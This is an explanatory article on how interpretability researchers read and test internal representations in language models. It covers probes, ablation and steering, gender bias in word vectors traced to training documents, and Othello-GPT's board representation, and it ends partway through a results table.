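# How researchers find internal representations in language models and trace biases to training data

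## What is inside a language model, and what counts as a representation or a bias

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives the probability of each possible next piece of text. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are neural networks, which calculate these probabilities through long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations are called weights. They are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure goes through a vast body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the predictions come closer to the words that actually follow. Engineers choose the procedure and the text, but they don't choose what the weights end up encoding, and they can't tell by looking at the billions of weights.

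Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what is inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do, and traces its roots to long before current models. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that small networks could learn units that encode recognisable properties of concepts. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built a large catalogue of the linguistic information inside networks. By mid-2024 they had sparse autoencoders that worked on models with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned patterns.

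Some of this research concerns bias. People write about women and men, and about nurses and engineers, in uneven ways, and a model trained on their writing can learn that bias. Researchers have looked for internal states that encode gender, race or political slant, tested whether models' answers depend on them, and tried to trace them to particular training texts.

### From tokens to probabilities

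A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose each word in the input "The nurse said that" is one token. For each token, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage, the list for "that" is the same whatever words come before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that with embeddings alone, a model could predict the next token only from the current one, using pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

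The rest of the network is a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96), and each layer adds something to the list. This design is the transformer. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the list for the token at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where *a* is what the attention heads of that layer contribute and *f* is what its neurons contribute. The list *h*, at one layer and for one token, is an activation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, information that enters the sum stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

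Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the token "that", a head computes a weight for "that" itself and for every earlier token, and these weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of those tokens' activations, multiplies the average by a fixed table of numbers, and adds the result to the activation of "that". If the weight on "nurse" is 0.9, most of what the head adds comes from "nurse", and the activation at "that" now carries information about the person under discussion, which the word "that" doesn't provide on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that choosing which tokens to draw on and choosing what to copy from them are separate computations.

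Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies each entry of the activation by a separate weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function that in the simplest case turns negative values into zero. It then scales a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds it to the running sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the incoming weights as a pattern detector and the outgoing list as what is added to the running sum when the pattern is present. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the activation has entries.

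After the last layer, the model compares the final activation at "that" with one stored list for each token in its vocabulary, again by multiplying entry by entry and summing. Each sum is that token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the only candidates were "she", "he" and "they", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

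Because the final activation is a sum, the logit of "she" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, each neuron and the original embedding (a rescaling step between layers complicates this slightly). Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly contributed to putting "she" ahead of "he".

### Features as directions

An activation with two entries can be drawn as a point on a plane, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Activations with thousands of entries can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is a fixed arrow in this space. To measure how far an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add the products. The result can indicate how strongly some concept is present.

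Many researchers suppose that language models encode properties of their input as directions, and they call such a property a feature. They also use the word for the direction itself, which causes some confusion. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and they use several.

A model needs far more features than an activation has entries, so it can't give each feature its own entry. Elhage and colleagues find that the best way to fit three equally important and equally rare features into two dimensions is to point their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For example, "in French" could be the direction (1, 0), "about cooking" the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and "computer code" the direction (−0.5, −0.87). A text with several of these properties is represented by the sum of their directions.

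| Text | Activation | French reading | Cooking reading | Code reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| French recipe program | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a neuron-like function turns negative readings into zero, the French novel correctly registers as French and nothing else. The French recipe registers as having both its properties, each at half strength. A text with all three properties registers as having none of them, because the arrows cancel. The scheme works as long as texts rarely combine these properties.

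In this arrangement, called superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, and their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and saw superposition emerge once the features were rare enough. When features were common, the networks kept the most important few and dropped the rest. For full-sized language models, superposition remains a well-supported hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats it as a useful working assumption that may turn out to be false. The hypothesis is plausible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model can store many features with much less overlap than the triangle has.

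Superposition also explains why inspecting a network's units one by one often reveals little. In the triangle example, the first entry of the activation changes for French, cooking and code. Neurons in real models also often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that span many units.

### Reading information out, and testing whether the model uses it

David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, said in the interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of the subject comes down to two questions, "what does it know, and what does it use?" Researchers use different experiments to answer each one.

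Researchers' standard tool for finding what information can be read from a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, such as sentences about women and sentences about men, trains the probe to tell the two sets apart, and checks its accuracy on texts it was not trained on. The simplest probes divide the space of activations with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is a candidate for the feature.

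High probe accuracy can be misleading because a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself, relying little on the model's representations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check in which researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task and count only the difference between its accuracy on that task and its accuracy on the real property.

Even a perfect probe can find information that plays no part in the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. Its first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, its second holds the sum of all three, and its third holds the third number. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers without error for any input, which could lead a researcher to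 conclude wrongly that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. The output is a copy of the second unit, so it is still 9 when the first unit is set to zero.

Ablation sets a component to zero to see what changes. Patching replaces a component's value with the one that a different input produced. For example, the input 3, 4, 4 gives units of 7, 11 and 4. Replacing the original 5 with this 7 leaves the output at 9, but replacing the original 9 with the 11 changes the output to 11, which shows that the output comes from the unit that held the 9. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues report a case in which subtracting a direction for positive sentiment made a model write negative text.

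Trained models may carry information that they have no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and networks with less capacity did this less. This seems to conflict with Beckmann and Queloz's claim that a model will never learn a distinction that brings no gain in prediction, but the result and the claim may concern different things. A property already present in the input can survive to a late layer merely because nothing removed it, even if training built nothing to detect it.

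A probe can also appear to find a concept that the activations don't contain, because they contain a correlated property instead. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes probes that failed in this way, and their accuracy rose as the correlation did. This matters a good deal for bias, because a probe for gender, trained on text in which most of the nurses are women, may be detecting occupation.

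*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, uses the properties that probes can read from its activations. The study removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and measured the damage to BERT's word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a newer and narrower study, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, another Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into learned features. Only about 12% of the features that lined up best with the probe were also among those to which the model's True or False answer was most sensitive. Ablating this shared group flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the group's size,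 compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

These figures cover one probe in one model, and the gap narrowed to about 12% versus 8.5% on fresh data, so they don't show that probes find nothing useful. A direction that a probe finds is still a reasonable place to start an intervention.

Interventions can also mislead. Setting an activation to zero can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so odd output is weak evidence of what the activation normally does. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides its contribution. When features overlap, removing one can also change the reading of another. In the triangle above, removing the French direction from the activation of an English recipe lowers the cooking reading from 1 to 0.75, even though the text contains no French. Steering hard enough along a direction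 may change what a model writes even if the model normally makes little use of that direction.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

"Bias" can mean three things. The first is a skew in the training text, as there would be if 90 of every 100 sentences with a nurse and a pronoun used "she". The second is association bias, a link between a social group and an attribute in the model's internal states or predictions, such as a preference for "she" over "he" after "The nurse said that". The third is unequal treatment, where the model's decision about a person differs when somebody changes only the person's group, for instance by turning "Mr Hall" into "Ms Hall" in an otherwise identical job application.

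A skew in the training data can produce an association in the model, and that association can produce unequal treatment, but neither step always happens.

Suppose that the 100 sentences about nurses also give the nurse's name, Mary or John. A model can then predict the pronoun from the name, and associating the pronoun with the job would barely improve its predictions, so it may not learn that association even though the data is skewed. Conversely, a text collection could pair "nurse" with "she" and "he" equally often and still surround "nurse" with words like "maternity", which often appear near "she" elsewhere. A model might well learn to associate "nurse" with "she" from this unevenness, but counting pronouns next to "nurse" wouldn't reveal it.

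A model can also contain an association that does not affect a particular decision. A model that prefers "she" after "The nurse said that" may still give Mr Hall and Ms Hall the same score, because the score depends on their years of experience and the information about gender has no effect on it, like the unused unit in the adding network. Developers may also train a model not to produce biased statements, but Bau warns in the interview with Mounk that this does not guarantee that the processing underneath is free of bias.

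A model can treat people unequally without having learned a stereotype. An instruction in the prompt to prefer women would make it treat the two applicants differently even if it had been trained on perfectly balanced text and its weights contained no link between women and nursing. An unfamiliar surname that splits into many tokens could conceivably have the same effect by making the whole application harder to process.

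Applying one of these labels does not show that something has gone wrong. A collection of texts in which most nurses are women may accurately reflect the profession. A medical model would be right to treat patients unequally by raising the possibility of pregnancy for a woman with nausea but not for a man.

### Five questions to put to a claim about a representation

A claim such as "this model represents gender" or "this is where the bias sits" combines several claims that need different evidence. Beckmann and Queloz separate a number of these, including whether an internal state responds to only one thing, whether it has effects, and whether it can be wrong. Adding a question about origins brings the total to five.

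1. Can a researcher read the information out of the model's activations? A probe that does clearly better than its control is evidence that the answer is yes.
2. Does the model use the information? Only ablation, patching, steering or some other intervention bears on this.
3. Does the located part do this and little else? A direction found with sentences about women and men might also carry age or occupation, and ablating it might damage abilities that have nothing to do with gender.
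4. What in the training text produced it? The most direct test is to change the text and train again. Where that costs too much, researchers turn to estimates such as influence functions, formulas for how a model would change if one training text counted for more or less.
5. By what standard could it be wrong? If a model's internal state marks a nurse as a woman, the standard might be the sentence at hand, in which the nurse is a man. It might be employment statistics, or a principle of fairness. The same state can pass one of these and fail another.

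An internal state can vary with gender without being about gender, but only a state that is about gender can misrepresent someone's gender. Philosophers who study representation want to know what makes a state about gender, while engineers want to know whether treating it as a representation of gender helps predict or improve the model's behavior.

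## Gender in word vectors and the documents behind it

Researchers first traced a social bias from text into learned numbers, and then back to particular documents, by studying word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word wherever it occurs. Transformers still begin by looking up a similar list, called an embedding, for each token. In the 2010s, though, programmers could download word vectors as a finished product and build them into a search engine or a program for reading CVs.

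### Learning a word from its neighbours

Two methods dominated, word2vec and GloVe. One version of word2vec, which *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describes, goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the words nearby. GloVe counts first. It builds a table *X* in which the entry *X<sub>ij</sub>* records how often word *j* occurs near word *i*, and then looks for vectors that satisfy this relation as nearly as possible:

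$$w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of word *i*, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is a second vector for word *j*, used when it appears as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Each word has its own constants *b* and *c*, which mostly account for how common it is. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats both methods as ways of compressing a table of co-occurrences.

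One widely used set of GloVe vectors represents each of 2.2 million words with 300 numbers, whereas a full table of co-occurrence counts would need 2.2 million entries per word. Because of this compression, words that have similar neighbours get similar vectors, even if they rarely appear side by side.

Word vectors pick up social associations in the same way. If people write about nurses in much the same terms as women, "nurse" ends up nearer to "woman" than to "man". The procedure doesn't distinguish between neighbours a word has because of its meaning and those it has because of who usually did the job or what journalists thought worth printing.

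Counting word pairs would miss some of this. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers often leave common assumptions unsaid. By that count, "nurse" would be a male word, but its vector is closer to "female" because the vector reflects all of the word's neighbours.

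### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. Subtracting one word's vector from another's often isolates a relation between the two words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". It is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", which gave the paper its title. Such analogies are weak evidence on their own. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that the usual search for an analogy excludes the word it starts from, so "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" can never be the answer.

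A direction for gender gives firmer evidence. The researchers took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. The ten differences would be parallel if the words in each pair differed only in gender, but they aren't, partly because words have other uses ("man" is also an exclamation) and partly because the counts are noisy. So the researchers computed the single direction that captures as much of the ten differences as possible, and it accounted for most of the variation among them. They measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along this direction, but only for words that ought to be neutral, which excludes words like "brother" that are supposed to lean male.

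A small made-up example uses vectors with three entries and only one pair. Suppose "she" is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and "he" is (−0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The difference is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has length one and can serve as the gender direction. If "nurse" is (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) and "engineer" is (0.1, 0.5, −0.7), their projections on it are

$$\text{nurse: } 0.4(0.8) + 0.1(-0.6) + 0.7(0) = 0.26$$

$$\text{engineer: } 0.1(0.8) + 0.5(-0.6) - 0.7(0) = -0.22$$

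so "nurse" leans towards "she" and "engineer" towards "he".

In the real vectors, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers to rate how stereotyped each occupation was. The ratings agreed moderately with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he" (rank correlation 0.51). The occupations fell in much the same order in GloVe vectors trained on web pages (rank correlation 0.81), so the pattern is not limited to one method or to news writing.

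The direction is still an imperfect measure of meaning. The word "male" falls on the female side, although less far than "female" does. The researchers guess that phrases like "male nurse" cause this.

To reduce the bias, they subtracted the part of each neutral word's vector that lay along the gender direction. They also adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before the change and 6% after it. The adjusted vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests of quality.

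### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which came out the same summer, presents a test that measures bias without first choosing a direction. The test is adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of an association. *Science* published the work the next year as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017).

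The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction time with the cosine between two vectors, which is their product divided by both their lengths. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, mathematics words and arts words), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (male and female words). For each target word *w* it computes

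$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive if the word sits closer to the male words. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

If *s* averages 0.10 for the mathematics words and −0.06 for the arts words, and its standard deviation over all of them is 0.10, then *d* is 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. The test checks whether chance could produce such a gap by reshuffling the target words between *X* and *Y* many times and counting how often a random split gives a gap at least as large.

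The 2016 preprint gives these results for GloVe vectors from a huge crawl of the web:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.06 |
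| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.24 |

In each row, the first target set is associated with the first attribute set. Psychologists had found all six associations in people, but the sizes here can't be compared with theirs because the variation is between words rather than between people.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also computed how much closer the vectors for 50 occupations were to female words than to male words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to American labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

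The vectors correlate well with employment statistics, but they could still exaggerate the gender differences between occupations. The correlation would be just as high if the vectors placed every occupation twice as far from neutral, because correlation ignores scale.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) measured gender associations in text from 25 languages and found that they strongly predicted the implicit associations of the languages' speakers, in data from 656,636 people. Language may shape speakers' judgments, as Lewis and Lupyan suggest, but speakers with strong associations also write the text.

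*ML-EAT* (2024) describes WEAT as still one of the most widely used bias measures in computational social science. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

### Which articles produced the score

The association tests did not show which texts the bias came from. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) addressed this question, which they say they introduced, in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They define a document's contribution as the WEAT score of vectors trained on the whole collection minus the score of vectors trained without that document. One of their collections held 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Retraining once for each article was impractical, so they estimated the effect of removing it.

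1. GloVe sees only the table of co-occurrences, and that table is the sum of one small table per article. Removing an article means subtracting its table.
2. An influence function, whose formula a later section gives, estimates how the word vectors would shift in response. Brunet and colleagues treat the neighbour vectors *u* and the constants as fixed, which lets them solve for each word's vector separately.
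3. The science-and-arts version of WEAT depends on only 32 words. For each article they re-estimate the vectors of whichever of these words it contains, and recompute the score.

Brunet and colleagues could not check the estimates one article at a time, because training GloVe twice on the same text gives slightly different vectors, and this random variation hides the effect of a single article. Instead, they removed sets of 10 to 1,000 documents from a small collection of Simple English Wikipedia articles and sets of 100 to 10,000 from the *Times*, and trained five new sets of vectors on the remaining text each time. The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the measured scores (an *r*² of at least 0.985 for each combination of collection and test). When a removal reversed the bias, the estimates understated the size of the change but still ranked the document sets correctly.

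Of 40 sets that the method picked out as influential, 38 changed the score significantly when removed. Only two of 36 random sets did, which is about what chance would produce. In the Wikipedia collection, removing the ten articles the method rated as most bias-increasing cut the science-and-arts score by 40%. Removing the ten picked out by a simpler method based on word counts cut it by only 4%.

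Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 *Times* articles that had contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the collection, and trained word2vec on the rest. Word2vec's bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the articles had been selected using only GloVe.

Most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles changed the score in the direction a reader would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers raised it, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" lowered it. So did four articles with headlines about estrogen or hormone therapy, which presumably discuss women as patients rather than as scientists. Both kinds of article can lower the score because WEAT measures only how close the words are.

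Rare words also distort the measured bias. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector is based on few occurrences, so a handful of articles can change it substantially. Removing 0.07% of the *Times* articles reversed the sign of the bias, which Brunet and colleagues attribute partly to the weakness of the test. This tiny share of the articles controlled the score, but they were not necessarily the source of the newspaper's association between men and science. Removing the 10,000 articles that most increased the bias, or the 10,000 that most decreased it, also shifted the science and arts words along a gender axis in the expected direction, so the effect was not confined to WEAT.

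### What remains after the direction is gone

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined what was left in word vectors after debiasing. They tested the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and those of Zhao and colleagues, who had trained theirs to push gender into a single entry of each vector that users could then discard.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. They clustered the debiased vectors for these words into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original male and female lists with 92.5% accuracy for Bolukbasi's vectors and 85.6% for Zhao's. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors for 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original leaning in 88.9% of cases for Bolukbasi's vectors and 96.5% for Zhao's,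 where guessing would give 50%.

The made-up vectors from earlier, with two words added, show how this can happen:

| Word | Original vector | Projection | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.26 | (0.19, 0.26, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.37, 0.6) |
| engineer | (0.1, 0.5, −0.7) | −0.22 | (0.28, 0.37, −0.7) |
| captain | (0.2, 0.6, −0.5) | −0.20 | (0.36, 0.48, −0.5) |

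Every vector in the last column has a projection of zero on the gender direction, but the sign of its third entry still separates the two groups. "She" and "he" have the same third entry, so the gender direction is zero there, and removing the projection leaves that entry unchanged.

Removing the direction also hardly changes which words are close together. The product of the "nurse" and "receptionist" vectors is 0.64, of which the gender direction contributes only 0.26 × 0.28 = 0.07. Its contribution is usually smaller in the real vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average absolute projection of 0.08 for 327 occupations, and the direction would contribute less than 0.01 to the similarity of two occupations at that average. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" after debiasing.

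Bolukbasi and colleagues had called this kind of leftover association indirect bias. They found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. The share can be that high because the two words have little else in common. After debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower among the words closer to "softball" than to "football", but they didn't measure how much indirect bias remained overall.

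Bolukbasi's measurements support the claim that positions along a direction may track a stereotype. But removing the direction from these vectors does not remove the bias, so the bias is not located only there. A score calculated from the direction can't show whether bias remains, because it falls to zero by construction once the direction is gone. A better check is to train a new classifier on what remains of the vectors.

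That check has a weakness, because a classifier could tell many of the words apart by subject matter. The lists that Gonen and Goldberg used include "breastfeeding" and "diets" on the female side and "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the male side. This makes it less clear that the remaining numbers represent gender, but a hiring program could still favour men because of their sports vocabulary. Removing everything that correlates with gender would be drastic, because it could also remove the reasonable association between "nurse" and "caregiver".

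None of this work shows a deployed program treating people unequally because of its word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a search engine ranks John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer scientists.

### From fixed vectors to activations

In a current language model, "nurse" has a different activation in "he is a nurse" than in "she is a nurse", so a test must specify the surrounding sentence as well as the word. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of WEAT by Kurita and colleagues that inserts the target and attribute words into sentence templates. The result may depend partly on which templates are used.

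Researchers can still, in principle, find a direction by subtracting paired examples and project new cases onto it, using activations from matched sentences instead of word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg's objection also still applies. It is arguably more pressing because a model has many layers, and a later one may use whatever an intervention left behind. However, because a language model also makes predictions, researchers can patch an activation and see whether the next word changes, as they have done for gender in GPT-2.

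Brunet's shortcut is harder to apply to transformers. It works because GloVe reduces each document to a small table that can be subtracted, and because each word's vector can be solved for separately. A transformer also learns from word order, and most of its weights take part in processing every token, so an astronomer's obituary and a football report adjust many of the same weights. Brunet's check by retraining still works for transformers, but it takes far more computation.

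## The board state inside a model trained on Othello moves

In a board game such as Othello, the rules and the moves so far determine what is on every square, so researchers can compare a claimed representation of the board with the right answer. A claim to have found gender in the vector for "nurse" is hard to check because nobody can say exactly what that vector ought to contain about gender.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

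### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It has eight layers and activations with 512 entries. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares that players can move to, and the input doesn't show which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and the other on about 112,000 championship games.

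On new games, the synthetic version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

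The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only weight and add the entries of an activation, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. They got about 27% wrong on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little that linear probes could read. A probe with its own hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer.

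*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe in this experiment might be working out the board itself. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the same probe got about 25% wrong on the untrained network. For stronger evidence, they edited an activation in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one on E6, and then let the model continue. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

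After such an edit, the model's most probable moves should be the legal moves on the edited board. If that board has eight legal moves, the model's top eight should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move on the model's list and each legal move missing from it as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model could hardly have got the right moves for these impossible boards from memorised games. The encoded board therefore affects the output. Beckmann and Queloz report that some philosophers require such an effect for something to count as a genuine representation.

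### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding in the same synthetic model by changing only the probe's labels. Their probe classified discs as "mine", for the player about to move, or "yours", for the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

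A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let *o* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc's colour is then the product

$$c = t \times o$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the model encodes *t* and *o* along separate directions. A linear probe for colour has to find numbers *a*, *b* and *k* such that *at* + *bo* + *k* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways of being black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, and adding these shows that *k* must be positive. The two ways of being white show in the same manner that *k* must be negative. No such probe exists, even though the activation contains everything needed to work out the colour.

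The 75% fits this explanation. On average, slightly more than half of the squares are occupied during a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 74%.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by steering each layer along the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without an edit. Some attention heads attended only to every second move, as a model would need to do to distinguish the player's moves from the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the linear representation and found it even in a model with a single layer.

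A probe can therefore fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong concept. Black and white are the natural categories for someone looking at the board, but a player deciding on a legal move only needs to know which discs are their own and which are their opponent's. Nanda and colleagues call the mistake "projecting our preconceptions". It could easily happen with social categories such as gender. A linear probe for gender might fail on a model that encodes only whether two people in a sentence have the same gender, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has no information about gender. Even with better labels, separate linear probes may miss structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that such probes don't take into account that squares and colours are distinct concepts.

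### Shortcuts late in the game

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the model updates its encoding of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this account is incomplete, because from about move 30 the predictions from an early layer were often correct for all the legal moves before any layer encoded the whole board correctly. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the encoded board still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The model therefore seems to use both the encoded board and some shortcuts.

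Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the synthetic model gives to illegal moves. This total grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported is compatible with this because it counts only the most probable move. Nanda's board probes also become less accurate late in the game, but nobody has shown that either change causes the other.

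Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move breaks. A simpler detector, which measures only how far the activation shifts from one move to the next, scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not establish whether the model uses any of this information.

### Legal moves without a coherent board

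A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

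They therefore propose looking at longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. They call this compression. If two sequences lead to different positions, the model should accept some continuations after the first that it rejects after the second, and these should be the ones that are legal only after the first. They call this distinction, and measure its precision (what share of the model's distinctions are correct) and recall (what share of the true distinctions the model makes). A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

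They tried these tests on both versions of Othello-GPT and on transformers that they had trained on directions for routes through Manhattan:

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
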